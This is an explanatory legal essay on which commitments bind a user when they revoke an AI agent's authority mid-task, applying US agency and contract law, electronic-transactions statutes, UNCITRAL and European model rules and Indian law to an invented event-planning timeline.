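# Commitments already in progress when a user revokes an AI agent's authority

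## Authority, revocation and a task stopped partway

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task of several steps for someone without asking for approval at each step. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, uses the example of an email to explain how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot helps to draft the email, while an agent finds the information needed, then writes and sends the email. Once the agent has sent an email, placed an order, made a booking or made an offer, another person can act on it. The user is the person or firm for whom the agent acts, the provider is the company that runs the agent, and the third party is the seller, hotel or caterer with whom the agent deals.

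A user may want to stop an agent partway through a task. By then the agent may have ordered goods, reserved a room, made an offer that is still unanswered and passed part of the job to another agent. Stopping the software does not determine what happens to those steps, and some may already oblige the user to pay.

People already use AI agents to organise events. Konsel-Taylor (2026), in *AI can plan your dream event*, writes that agents can book a venue and move money in seconds, asks who is responsible when a booking fails, and calls for a "human emergency brake". In June 2026 a group of AI agents organised a public event in San Francisco. According to the machine-written summary in AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), the agents chose between two venues, and Larissa Schiavo, the human organiser assigned to help them, then signed the rental agreement. When no person has to sign, the agent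 accepts the venue's terms itself, and a user who revokes its authority a few minutes later may be too late.

### Agency and the two kinds of authority

Agency law governs how one person acts for another. In the United States it is mostly common law, built up by courts case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, sets out such law in numbered sections in its Restatements. Restatements are not statutes and courts are free to depart from them, but they carry unusual weight in agency law. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, DeMott credits the three successive Restatements of Agency with making the law more uniform across states, and compares their standing to that of the leading treatises in other fields. DeMott was the reporter, or principal drafter, of the third, so this is partly an insider's assessment. Seven states have put many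 of the general rules into legislation, but DeMott writes that outcomes there often match those that common-law courts reach.

The definitions come from the official text of the third Restatement, as given in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which the principal shows assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. "Fiduciary" means that the agent owes the principal loyalty.

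Both sides have to consent to an agency relationship. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2024), a teaching text, gives the example of a bicycle shop owner who advertises for staff. A stranger walks in and starts serving customers without speaking to the owner. The stranger is not the owner's agent, because the owner wanted an agent but never agreed to this one.

In these terms, the user of an AI agent is the principal. Whether the software can legally be an agent is a separate question. DeMott and Tan, in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, caution that the legal definition does not necessarily cover everything called an agent in commerce.

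An agent with authority can bind the principal, that is, give the principal rights and duties towards a third party. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when it takes a legally significant step, it reasonably believes from what the principal has told or shown it that the principal wants that step taken. The test applies afresh to each act, so an agent whose task is stopped partway can have actual authority for an order at ten o'clock and none for another at a quarter past. The test is awkward to apply to software because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes.

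An agent's actual authority includes acts "necessary or incidental" to what the principal wants to achieve, even if the principal never mentioned them. In Open Casebook's example, an agent whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy fuel on the principal's behalf, but not a new gaming system. Likewise, a user who asks an AI agent to arrange an event need not list everything the event requires.

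Under section 2.03, apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief "is traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning the principal's own words or conduct. The agent need not have any actual authority. Suppose a firm tells its suppliers that a certain buyer places its orders, then privately tells the buyer to spend no more than $1,000 at a time. An order for $1,500 exceeds the buyer's actual authority, but a supplier unaware of the limit can probably still hold the firm to the order, because the firm itself gave the supplier reason to trust the buyer.

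The requirement that the belief trace back to the principal helped decide *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska*, a Nebraska case in Open Casebook's materials. Frank Koricic had for years signed medical papers for his elderly mother, who read little English. When she entered a nursing home in 2005, she stayed in her room while he went to an office with an employee and signed the admission papers. Among them was an optional agreement to take any dispute to private arbitration instead of court. After her death he sued the home for negligence, and the home invoked the agreement. The appeal court held that he had actual authority to sign what admission required, but not an optional agreement giving up his mother's right to a trial. The home's argument from apparent authority also failed, because his mother had done nothing to suggest to the home that he could sign such an agreement for her,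 and his own willingness to sign could not create that authority.

DeMott and Tan mention one situation in which an agent's own conduct can count, which is when the principal has made the agent the sole point of contact with the third party. A user who leaves all correspondence with a supplier to an AI agent is close to that situation.

### Revocation

A principal may revoke an agent's actual authority at any time. Section 3.10(1) of the Restatement applies "notwithstanding any agreement between principal and agent", so a principal who promises to keep an agent on for a year can still end the agent's authority early. The principal may owe the agent compensation for breaking the promise, but DeMott notes that the principal has the power to terminate the authority "albeit in breach of contract". For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to such a promise is the user's contract with the provider.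 By the same reasoning, a subscription with months left to run would not stop the user from revoking the agent's authority.

The narrow exceptions to the rule that authority can be revoked concern powers held as security, such as a lender's power to sell property if a debt goes unpaid, and certain irrevocable proxies for voting shares. Neither closely resembles an instruction to do an ordinary task such as booking a caterer.

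Under section 3.10(1) of the 2006 Restatement, the principal revokes authority by communicating with the agent, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. That moment is usually not hard to identify with a human agent, but a program may receive a message and continue its current step for some time before reading it. The Restatement's text does not discuss that interval.

Third parties may not know that a user has revoked an agent's authority. Section 3.11 therefore adds that the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that this rule is hard on users of AI agents, because an agent can deal with many third parties faster than ordinary notices can reach them, and the user stays exposed until the notices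 arrive. The paper promotes its own remedy, a system that would send each revocation directly to the third parties' computers, so it has some reason to overstate the problem. But the exposure itself follows from section 3.11.

Revocation is also distinct from stopping the software. A user can write "you no longer act for me" to a program that keeps running, or shut the program down without telling any third party. In computer science, "revocation" means cancelling a digital permission, which raises a similar difficulty. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. Cancelling a permission may block a purchase that has not yet gone through, but it cannot recall information that a recipient already has.

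### Offer, acceptance and contract

In law, too, it matters how far a dealing has progressed, and the stages are those of contract formation. A contract is a promise, or a set of promises, that the law will enforce. People usually make one by offer and acceptance. *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017) reprints the relevant sections of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. An offer shows willingness to make a bargain that the other person can conclude simply by agreeing. Acceptance is agreement to the terms offered; a reply that changes an important term is a counter-offer, which the first person may refuse. Each side must also give or promise something of value, called consideration. *Formation of a Binding Contract* (2024), a model jury instruction from Massachusetts, gives the example of a homeowner who promises a neighbour $20 to mow the lawn.

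Courts go by what the parties showed each other, not their private intentions. Davis's materials describe a buyer who signs a contract for a flat, honestly believing that it only reserves the flat. Under this objective approach, the buyer has bought the flat.

According to the Massachusetts instruction, an offer ends at its stated deadline or, if it states none, after a reasonable time. The person who made the offer may withdraw it at any time before acceptance, as long as the other side learns of the withdrawal first, even indirectly. If Smith offers Jones a car for $1,000, sells it to Brown instead, and Jones learns of the sale from Smith's spouse, Jones can no longer accept. A deadline does not ordinarily oblige the person who made the offer to keep it open until then. An option contract does, because it is a separate binding promise to keep an offer open, which the other side has typically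 paid for.

American lawyers use "revoke" for both an agent's authority and an offer, so the two are easy to confuse. A user revokes an AI agent's authority by telling the agent, but withdrawing an offer requires getting word to the person who received it.

### A launch event, called off at 10:10

Consider an invented case. A user asks an AI agent to arrange a launch event, and the agent sets to work at once.

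| Time | What happens | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | The AI agent orders lamps, and the seller accepts | $2,000 |
| 10:03 | The AI agent places a room on a 24-hour hold | Free |
| 10:05 | The AI agent makes a caterer an offer, open until noon | $5,000 |
| 10:07 | The AI agent engages a second agent to handle printing | – |
| **10:10** | **The user sends the AI agent a revocation** | – |
| 10:11 | The AI agent accepts a venue's quote | $3,000 |
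| 10:12 | The AI agent's software reads the revocation | – |
| 10:14 | The caterer accepts the offer made at 10:05 | (the same $5,000) |
| 10:20 | The second agent orders programmes | $800 |

If the user has to honour everything in the table, they owe $10,800. When the user sends the revocation at 10:10, the $2,000 lamp order is the only commitment a third party has accepted. Whether the user owes the remaining $8,800 depends on what happens in the next ten minutes. The user sends the revocation only to the AI agent, and the facts include no message from the user to the caterer, the venue or the second agent.

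The lamp seller accepted nine minutes before the user revoked the agent's authority. Does the revocation affect a contract that has already been formed? If not, what would it cost the user to get out of it? The room hold is free and expires the next morning, but it is less clear what, if anything, the user and the room's owner owe each other until then.

The agent made the caterer an offer at 10:05, when nobody doubted its authority, but by the time the caterer accepted, the caterer's software had read the revocation. This raises the questions of whether an offer remains open after the agent loses the authority to make it, and who was responsible for telling the caterer if the user wanted the offer withdrawn.

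The venue's claim to the $3,000 depends partly on whether the agent still had actual authority when it accepted the quote at 10:11. The user had already sent the revocation, but the software had not yet read it. The answer depends on whether a program has notice of a message when it is sent, when it arrives, or when it is read. Even if the answer favours the user, the venue may rely on apparent authority, but it would then have to point to something that the user, not the software, had said or done.

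The programmes cost the least but are perhaps the most complicated item. The second agent ordered them eight minutes after the first agent's software had read the revocation, based on an engagement made at 10:07. Was the second agent acting for the user, or was it a supplier to the first agent? Did its authority end with the first agent's, or only once someone told it about the revocation?

The user may also want to keep a commitment, for example if the venue's price turns out to be good. Can the user adopt that booking afterwards and refuse the programmes?

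It also matters in practice whether any of the systems involved could have stopped the later steps, and whether anyone can tell afterwards which steps went through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes two purchasing agents working on a task that allows for one item. Each stays within its own limit, but together they can buy two. The same problem could arise when a user revokes one agent's authority and hands the event to a replacement. Without a record of the 10:01 order, the replacement might buy the lamps again.

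## The AI agent as legal agent or as tool

In the launch example, the AI agent accepts the venue's $3,000 quote at 10:11, after the user sends the revocation but before the AI agent reads it. A legal agent's actual authority lasts until the agent has notice of the revocation, but software is not a person who can have notice.

Section 1.04(4) of the Restatement defines notice more broadly than knowledge. A person has notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, have received an effective notification of it, or should know it to fulfil a duty to someone else. An agent who leaves a properly delivered letter unopened can therefore have notice of its contents. Under section 3.07(2), even a principal's death ends the agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it. Authority can also end without any message, once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal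 no longer agrees to the task.

All of this assumes someone who can know, receive or conclude something. Under the Restatement's commentary on section 1.04, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and is an instrument of the person who uses it. The user's act at 10:10 can still be understood as withdrawing authority, if agency law governs directly or by analogy, or else as merely trying to stop using a tool.

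### Agency law applied to software

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses economists' work on principal-agent problems, the costs and risks of delegating a task to someone else, to explain how delegation goes wrong. Kolt takes principles for dealing with these problems from the rules that common-law courts have developed for the relationship between principal and agent. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The example raises the questions of whether the agent may use any platform, whether it must check back with the user, whether it may pass work to other agents, and how the user can intervene.

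Kolt finds these questions useful whether or not software is a legal agent. Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies will carry over, because incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The same doubt applies to revocation, because a program that keeps acting after its authority is revoked does not risk personal liability as a human agent would.

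Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, find a closer parallel in the problem of incomplete instructions. Suppose a principal asks for a document to arrive by ten the next morning and allows up to $100 for postage. An agent who chooses a $95 courier over the $75 postal service, because the post has been unreliable, has probably acted within its authority. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded its authority and owes the principal the extra $50. Computer scientists face the same problem when they give a program an objective that omits some constraints.

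On this view, revocation is another instruction that changes what the agent can reasonably believe the user wants. But Riedl and Desai warn against treating AI agents and human agents as equivalent. A human agent agrees to act under the principal's control and is liable for exceeding their authority, while a program that overspends by $50 cannot pay the money back.

In the position paper *Agents Aren't Agents*, Cheong and colleagues go further, objecting that the analogy "invites misplaced reliance" because users may assume that the software owes them loyalty and will answer for its mistakes. A program cannot make agreements, hold property or lose a licence. It also acts on instructions from several parties, including the company that trained the model and the developer who built the product. The developer's instructions can override the user's for safety reasons. The program cannot be a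 sub-agent of the provider either, because a sub-agent must be personally liable to the principal.

In their view, this leaves the provider as the only plausible legal agent, fully responsible for what its software does. They imagine a literary agency, LitAI, whose software pitches new authors' books to publishers. LitAI, not the software, is each author's agent. By contrast, a customer who books a flight through an airline's own AI agent is at best a third party dealing with the airline.

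The objection is strongest against applying agency law directly to software. Riedl and Desai concede that a program is not a human agent, and Kolt's use of agency law does not depend on its being one. There is still disagreement about who should take the agent's place, which matters a great deal for revocation because a company, unlike a program, can have notice.

The provider theory is also open to challenge because agency requires the agent's consent. Many providers offer only software, unlike a literary agency, which offers to represent people. A provider whose terms describe it as a supplier can argue that it never agreed to act for the user. That label is not conclusive under the Restatement, but *Agents Aren't Agents* itself notes that providers often use their terms of service to narrow what users can claim.

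Under the agency account, whether the venue booking had actual authority depends on whether the agent is the software or the provider. If a court treats the software as the agent, the software had no reason at 10:11 to believe that the user had changed their mind, so it had actual authority and the user owes $3,000. If the provider is the agent, and the message reached its servers within seconds of being sent, then the provider had notice before its software accepted the quote. The booking then lacked actual authority, and the venue would have to rely on apparent authority.

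### The software as a tool

American legislation on electronic contracts took the second approach long before present-day AI agents existed. Nearly all the states have enacted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Section 2(6) defines an "electronic agent" as, essentially, a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to one without an individual's review. Despite the name, the drafters' comments describe it as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. The drafters also foresaw that AI might produce programs able to act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

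Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or what terms they reached. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, including an act done through an electronic agent. The record's effect depends on the context and circumstances in which it was created, and on other law.

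This gives the user one argument against paying the venue, which is that the circumstances surrounding the software's acceptance at 10:11 included a revocation. The user probably has to pay anyway, because the venue saw only an ordinary acceptance and contract law goes by what the parties showed each other. It also doesn't help the user that no human being wanted the room at 10:11. According to the drafters' comments, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine, and the user had put this machine to use that morning.

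The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law binds nobody until a state enacts it. In the guide published with the text, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated action, that procedure governs. Otherwise, the action "is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome does not by itself defeat attribution.

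The guide explains that the rule identifies the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operation, who benefits from the action, and the practices of the trade. That person need not know about the individual operations. In the example, the user started the software, chose the task and would have used the room. The provider controlled how quickly a message could interrupt the work, which weighs somewhat toward the provider, but it had little to gain from the booking. On most of the factors, the link to the user is stronger.

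The words "for that purpose" leave some doubt because UNCITRAL does not specify when to judge the purpose. At 10:01 the user was certainly using the system to arrange an event, but by 10:11 they arguably were not. UNCITRAL's working group considered a separate rule on state of mind, under which a person's intention might be inferred from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. That rule would have focused attention on the start of the task rather than the revocation. The drafters left it out, partly because national requirements vary so much, and left the matter to judges.

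Article 8 gives users limited protection, but it is optional even for states that adopt the rest. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A user who has just told the software to stop might meet the first condition, although someone who knows that messages take time to arrive might expect one more step. The second condition is not met, because the venue had no sign that anything had changed. If the user had copied the message to the venue at 10:10, Article 8 could well have released them.

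The tool account can therefore leave a user more exposed than agency law does. Suppose the software reads the revocation at 10:12 and then, through a fault, books a second room at 10:13. Under agency law, actual authority would have ended before the second booking on any view of notice. Article 7 could still attribute that booking to the user, who would need Article 8 or ordinary contract law to avoid it.

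The two accounts can also be combined. According to UNCITRAL, Article 7 does not displace the law of agency, and the person to whom an action is attributed may be using the system on behalf of someone else. So a provider could be both the tool's user and the customer's legal agent. A court would first attribute the 10:11 acceptance to the provider, then decide whether the provider still had authority to bind the customer. This is close to the position of Cheong and colleagues, and raises the same doubt about whether the provider ever consented.

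European proposals focus more on the user's means of control. The European Law Institute is an independent non-profit that drafts guidance on European law. Its fellows adopted model rules for AI "digital assistants" in consumer contracts on 15 April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). These rules are not legislation either, and they would not cover a launch event that a firm arranges for its business.

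According to the institute's summary in *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. A consumer could argue that nobody expects an assistant to accept a quote after being told to stop. It is open to argument whether a delay of one or two minutes is such a departure or just how the software normally works. At the same event, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University questioned whether the rules were fair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. Tang also asked whether treating assistants as tools really departs from agency theory, since the rules contain agent-like features. The reasonable expectations in Article 22 do serve much the same purpose as the limits of an agent's authority.

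Article 6 addresses control before a contract exists. Suppliers must build in either a confirmation model or an objection model, or allow consumers to opt out entirely. If the assistant had needed the user's confirmation, it would have shown the user the venue's quote, and the user could have withheld approval. An objection model would help only if the user still had time to object. But both models concern a particular contract, and neither determines when a general instruction to stop takes effect.

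Businesses could settle more of this by agreement. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft clauses for such agreements, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. Under these clauses, each party bears the effects of its own system's actions, with several possible exceptions for an "unexpected outcome". One proposed definition of that term covers any action that deviates from the parameters or objectives set by the user. If the parties agreed that an instruction to stop changes those objectives, the 10:11 acceptance would count as an unexpected outcome. Three of the four versions of the attribution clause then require the user to notify the other side promptly. The terms would apply only if the user and the venue had signed them beforehand or were dealing on a platform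 that imposes them.

### Three possible moments of notice

If agency law governs, notice could occur at one of three moments. The table covers the case where the message reaches the provider within seconds, and it leaves out apparent authority.

| Moment of notice | User | Provider | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sends the message (10:10) | Protected at once | May answer for steps it had no chance to stop | No actual authority to rely on |
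| Provider's system receives it (10:10, seconds later) | Protected on arrival | Bears the risk of delay inside its own system | No actual authority to rely on |
| Running agent processes it (10:12) | Owes $3,000 | Has less reason to shorten the delay | Can enforce the booking |

Sending is the hardest of the three to reconcile with section 3.10(1), which requires notice to the agent. A lost message would end the agent's authority, and only the user would know. The provider could then be at fault for work it had no reason to stop.

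Receipt has better support. Under section 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a recipient generally receives an electronic record when it enters a system that they have designated or use for such messages and from which they can retrieve it. The record must be in a form that the system can process, but no individual has to be aware of it. UNCITRAL's earlier Model Law on Electronic Commerce also has an article on the time of receipt. These rules fit the part of the Restatement's definition under which a person has notice once they have received an effective notification, but they do not determine whether receipt ends an agent's authority. The channel may matter too. A provider that has designated a cancellation button for stopping tasks could argue that a sentence typed into a chat window never reached the right system.

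Receipt also requires a recipient other than the user. A user who runs the software on their own computer has no provider to notify, and the message goes only to their own machine. That leaves only sending and processing to choose between.

Ending authority when the software processes the revocation follows the wording of the actual-authority test most closely, if one asks what the software "believed" at 10:11. But the software's design would then determine how long the user remains exposed. A program that checks for messages only after each long step would keep its authority longer than one that checks every second. It is also unclear what counts as processing, since software may log a message, queue it and pass it to the model at different times, all before any work stops.

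For software that a provider runs, receipt by the provider seems the best of the three. The user cannot speed up what happens inside the provider's system, and the venue cannot see it, so it makes sense for the provider to bear the risk of that delay. This is a policy argument, though. Neither the Restatement nor the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act settles the point for software, and the UNCITRAL and European texts contain no rule on when a revocation takes effect.

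Under some statutes, it matters less whether the software had notice. Under Montana's code, in *Circumstances That Terminate Agency Not Coupled With Interest* (2023), revocation ends an agency "as to every person having notice of the termination". The venue had no notice at 10:11, so if the software was a legal agent, the agency would still exist as to the venue, regardless of what notice the provider had received. The result is close to that under Article 8, which also depends on what the other party knew or should have known.

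*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a remedy in which each registered AI agent would carry a digital credential linked to its customer's consent. Withdrawing the agent's authority would take effect through that credential. A venue that checked it at 10:11 would find that it had lapsed and could refuse the acceptance. But if the venue had not joined the scheme, or the user's message had not cancelled the credential within the minute, the venue would still accept the booking.

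## Which steps already taken bind the user

Section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency defines an agent's actual authority as of the time of each act. Revocation therefore ends the agent's power to create new obligations but leaves existing ones in place. If an AI agent orders lamps at 10:01, when the user wants them, and the user revokes its authority at 10:10, the order still binds the user.

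The Indian Contract Act of 1872, which codifies much of India's contract and agency law, has a similar cut-off. Under the provision in LawX's *Section 203 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872*, a principal may generally revoke an agent's authority at any time before the agent has used it "so as to bind the principal". But some steps, such as an offer that has not been answered, have legal consequences without yet obliging anyone to pay. What the user owes therefore depends on how far each dealing had gone before the revocation.

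### Enquiries, drafts and agreements in principle

A price enquiry does not bind the user, because it does not invite the other side to conclude a bargain. An unsent draft does not bind the user either. Whether a message is an enquiry or an offer depends on its content. The *Principles of European Contract Law* are model rules that parties can choose to govern their contract. Under Article 2:201, a proposal is an offer if its terms are definite enough and its maker intends acceptance to produce a contract. Under Article 2:102, that intention depends on what the other party reasonably understood. If an AI agent writes "Can you feed 80 people on Friday for $5,000? If so, we're booked", it has made an offer, even if its log records the message as an enquiry.

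An online purchase can skip this stage. Article 2:201(3) presumes that a professional supplier who displays goods at stated prices is offering to sell them while stocks last. An AI agent that clicks "buy" then accepts that offer, and the user has almost no time to change their mind. American courts more often treat a shop's advertisement as an invitation to make offers. On that view, the click is the offer, and the user can withdraw it until the shop accepts.

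Under Article 2:301, a user can normally end unfinished negotiations, but a party who negotiates or breaks off talks contrary to good faith must pay for the losses this causes. One example in the article is continuing to negotiate "with no real intention of reaching an agreement". Revoking an AI agent's authority because plans have changed is hardly bad faith. But if the software misses the revocation and bargains with a florist for another hour about an event the user has called off, the florist could argue that the user was still negotiating with no intention of buying. The user's best answer is that they had tried to stop the talks. The florist's loss would probably be an hour's wasted work, much less than the price of the flowers.

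Under Article 2:302, confidential information that one side gives the other during negotiations must stay confidential whether or not a contract follows. A user who revokes the agent's authority therefore still may not pass on a private price list that a supplier shared during the negotiations.

Whether the user is bound is less clear when the AI agent has agreed on most points but not all. Under the Restatement of Contracts rules that Davis reprints, terms are certain enough if a court could tell from them whether someone had broken the contract and what remedy to give. Terms left open may show that the parties did not yet mean to make or accept an offer.

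The rules for sales of goods allow more gaps in an agreement. They come from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have enacted. H2O's *Formation*, a set of teaching materials, reprints several of them. Under section 2-204, a sales contract can be valid with terms missing if the parties intended a contract and a court has a reasonably certain basis for a remedy. Under section 2-305, even the price can be missing, and the buyer then owes a price that is reasonable at the time for delivery. But if the parties intended not to be bound until they fixed the price, there is no contract before then.

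Suppose at 10:09 the AI agent asks a florist for twenty arrangements for Friday and adds that they can settle the price later. If the florist agrees, the user probably owes a reasonable price for the flowers. If the AI agent had written "provided we can agree a price", the user would owe nothing. The two messages can look alike in quick correspondence.

Casual words can also complete a contract. In *Embry v. Hargadine*, a 1907 Missouri case in H2O's materials, Embry ran the sample department of a dry goods wholesaler. Eight days after his contract ran out, he told the company's president that he would leave at once unless he had a contract for another year. By Embry's account, the president answered "Go ahead, you're all right" and told him not to worry. The company later dismissed him, and the president denied promising anything. The appeal court held that, if Embry's account was true, the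 company had re-employed him for a year, because a reasonable person would have taken the answer as agreement. An AI agent that answers an insistent supplier with a friendly "all good, go ahead" could bind the user in the same way.

Providers can reduce the risk that steps already taken bind the user. Under section 21 of the Restatement of Contracts, a statement that a promise is not meant to affect legal relations may prevent a contract from forming. If an agent told every supplier that nothing was final until the user confirmed it, the user could revoke its authority with little consequence in more of its dealings.

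### The offer to the caterer

The AI agent's offer at 10:05 gave the caterer the power to form a $5,000 contract by accepting it. Creating that power had legal consequences for the user, so the agent's authority is judged as of 10:05, when the user had not yet revoked it.

Under Section 36 of the Restatement of Contracts, the caterer's power to accept the offer can end through rejection or a counter-offer by the caterer, the passing of time, withdrawal by the person who made the offer, the death or incapacity of either side, or the failure of a condition in the offer. The list does not include the end of an agent's authority. Deleting the agent's software does not count as the death of a party either, because the user is the one making the offer.

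Withdrawing an offer works only if the person who received it learns of the withdrawal. The Supreme Court of Texas applied this rule in *Virginia Angel v. Kyle Tauch*. Tauch owed a bank more than $6 million under a court judgment. On 11 April 2016 the bank emailed him what the court treated as an offer to settle for $2 million. Two days later, without telling him, it assigned the judgment to another of his creditors for collection. That creditor's lawyer told Tauch's lawyer about the assignment at 4:27 p.m. that day and sent a copy at about 5:23. Tauch emailed his acceptance at 6:12. The court held that he was too late, because he had already received proof that the bank had acted inconsistently with its offer.

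The news could come from someone other than the bank. Under section 43 of the Restatement of Contracts, reliable information from a third party is enough if it shows that the person who made the offer has taken definite action inconsistent with going ahead. A rumour that the recipient reasonably disbelieves is not enough, even if it later proves true. Some information must reach the recipient, who may otherwise rely on the offer "regardless of any undisclosed change in the offeror's state of mind", according to the commentary the court quotes.

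*Antwine v. Reed*, an older Texas case that the court discusses, is closer to the launch example. A landowner told a broker to take a property off the market, and the broker told the prospective buyer, who could then no longer accept. The landowner's instruction resembles the user's message at 10:10. But unlike the broker, the AI agent told the caterer nothing between reading the revocation at 10:12 and receiving the acceptance at 10:14. The offer was therefore still open, so the user owes the caterer $5,000.

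News of the revocation alone might not have helped the user. If the caterer had heard at 10:13 that the user had dismissed the AI agent, it could reasonably have assumed that the user still wanted the food and would arrange the rest personally. That assumption would not have been reasonable if the caterer had heard that the user had called off the event.

Under section 30 of the Restatement of Contracts, an offer invites acceptance by any reasonable medium unless it indicates otherwise. Replying to the address that sent the offer is plainly reasonable, which weakens any objection by the user that the agent had no authority to receive the caterer's acceptance. The objection would be stronger if the user had closed the account and the reply had bounced. Under Article 2:205 of the *Principles of European Contract Law*, the caterer's acceptance concludes the contract only when it reaches the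 user.

In India, the user was still free to revoke at 10:10 under section 203, because an unanswered offer had not yet bound them. But revoking does not by itself defeat the caterer's claim. Under LawX's *Section 208 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872*, the end of an agent's authority takes effect for the agent when the agent learns of it, and for third parties only when they learn of it.

In one of the Act's illustrations, a principal in Madras writes to an agent in Bombay with instructions to sell some cotton, then revokes that authority in a second letter. After receiving the second letter, the agent sells the cotton to a buyer who knows only of the first, takes the buyer's money and absconds. The buyer's payment is good against the principal, who bears the loss. The caterer has an even better case than this buyer because the AI agent still had authority when it made the offer.

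In another illustration, the principal promises the agent a 5 per cent commission on a sale, then posts a letter of revocation. Before it arrives, the agent sells the goods for 100 rupees. The sale binds the principal, and the agent earns five rupees. A provider that charges a fee for each purchase could likewise claim its fee for work its software did before the revocation became known. But it is uncertain what a program can "know", just as it is uncertain what it has notice of.

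### Offers that the user cannot withdraw

If the user had also written to the caterer at 10:10, the effect would have depended on where they were. In the United States the message would probably have worked, because the noon deadline was not a promise to keep the offer open.

Under Article 2:202(3) of the *Principles of European Contract Law*, an offer that states a fixed time for acceptance cannot be revoked, so the caterer would have had until noon to accept whatever the user wrote. The only exception is in Article 1:303, under which a notice has no effect if its withdrawal arrives before it or at the same time. The AI agent's offer presumably reached the caterer within seconds, so by 10:06 it was too late to withdraw it.

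American law has its own exceptions, and an AI agent can trigger them without the user noticing. The broadest for businesses is section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code. New York's current version, in the New York State Senate's *Firm Offers*, applies when a merchant offers to buy or sell goods in a "signed record" that gives assurance that the offer will stay open. The merchant cannot withdraw the offer during the stated time, or for a reasonable time if none is stated, up to three months, even if the other side paid nothing for the assurance. If the assurance appears on a form that the other side supplied, the merchant must sign it separately.

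Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-205* shows that the New York statute required a signed "writing" until 3 June 2026. The new word suits offers that software sends electronically. If a firm's AI agent sends a lamp seller a signed purchase offer that is "firm until Friday" and the firm revokes the agent's authority on Tuesday, the firm can still be held to the offer for three more days. The offer to the caterer is less likely to qualify, because catering is at least partly a service and "open until noon" reads more like a deadline than an assurance.

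The American Law Institute's *Restatement (2d) 25, 45 and 87* (1981) contains further exceptions that do not depend on a sale of goods. Under section 87, an offer becomes binding as an option if the person making it should expect the other side to act or hold back in some substantial way because of it before accepting, and the other side does so. The offer binds only as far as necessary to avoid injustice. A caterer who had turned away another client while considering a week-long offer might rely on this rule, but a caterer probably could not have given up anything substantial in the nine minutes between 10:05 and 10:14.

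Section 45 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts applies to offers that can be accepted only by performing, not by promising to perform. Suppose an AI agent offers to pay a designer $300 for delivering a poster. Once the designer starts the work, the user can no longer withdraw the offer, but the user owes the $300 only if the designer finishes the poster on the offer's terms.

An offer with no stated deadline can expire quickly. According to LawShelf, an online provider of legal courses, an offer made by telephone usually ends with the conversation. An offer that an AI agent makes in a live chat could plausibly end with the chat, though a court might compare it to an email instead.

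Even a stated deadline can be ambiguous when an agent deals with a provider in another time zone. The Principles of International Commercial Contracts (UNIDROIT, 2016) are another set of model rules that parties can adopt, drafted by an intergovernmental body that works on uniform private law. Under Article 1.12, a deadline normally follows the time zone where the party who set it has its place of business. If the user set a deadline of noon, it would therefore mean noon where the user does business, wherever the provider keeps its servers.

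### Offers received and the room hold

A quote that the AI agent has received but not answered does not oblige the user to pay. Under Article 2:204 of the *Principles of European Contract Law*, silence alone is not acceptance. The venue's $3,000 quote was unanswered until 10:11, so until then it did not oblige the user to pay.

Revocation does not cancel such a quote either. According to the official comments in UNIDROIT's *Chapter 2*, when a third party knows it is dealing with an agent, a communication to the agent affects the principal as if the principal had received it. So if the AI agent had not accepted the venue's quote, the user could have accepted it personally at 10:11.

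Under the same rule, Article 2.2.10(1) of UNIDROIT's Principles, the end of an agent's authority has no effect on a third party who neither knew nor ought to have known of it. A venue with no reason to know of the revocation that withdraws its quote by writing to the AI agent's inbox at 10:30 has probably notified the user, even if no one is still reading that inbox, so a user who revokes an agent's authority should keep access to its messages.

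Some earlier steps end an option instead of creating an obligation. If the AI agent had rejected a cheaper venue's offer at 10:08, that offer would have ended, and revoking the agent's authority two minutes later would not revive it. The venue would have to agree to it again.

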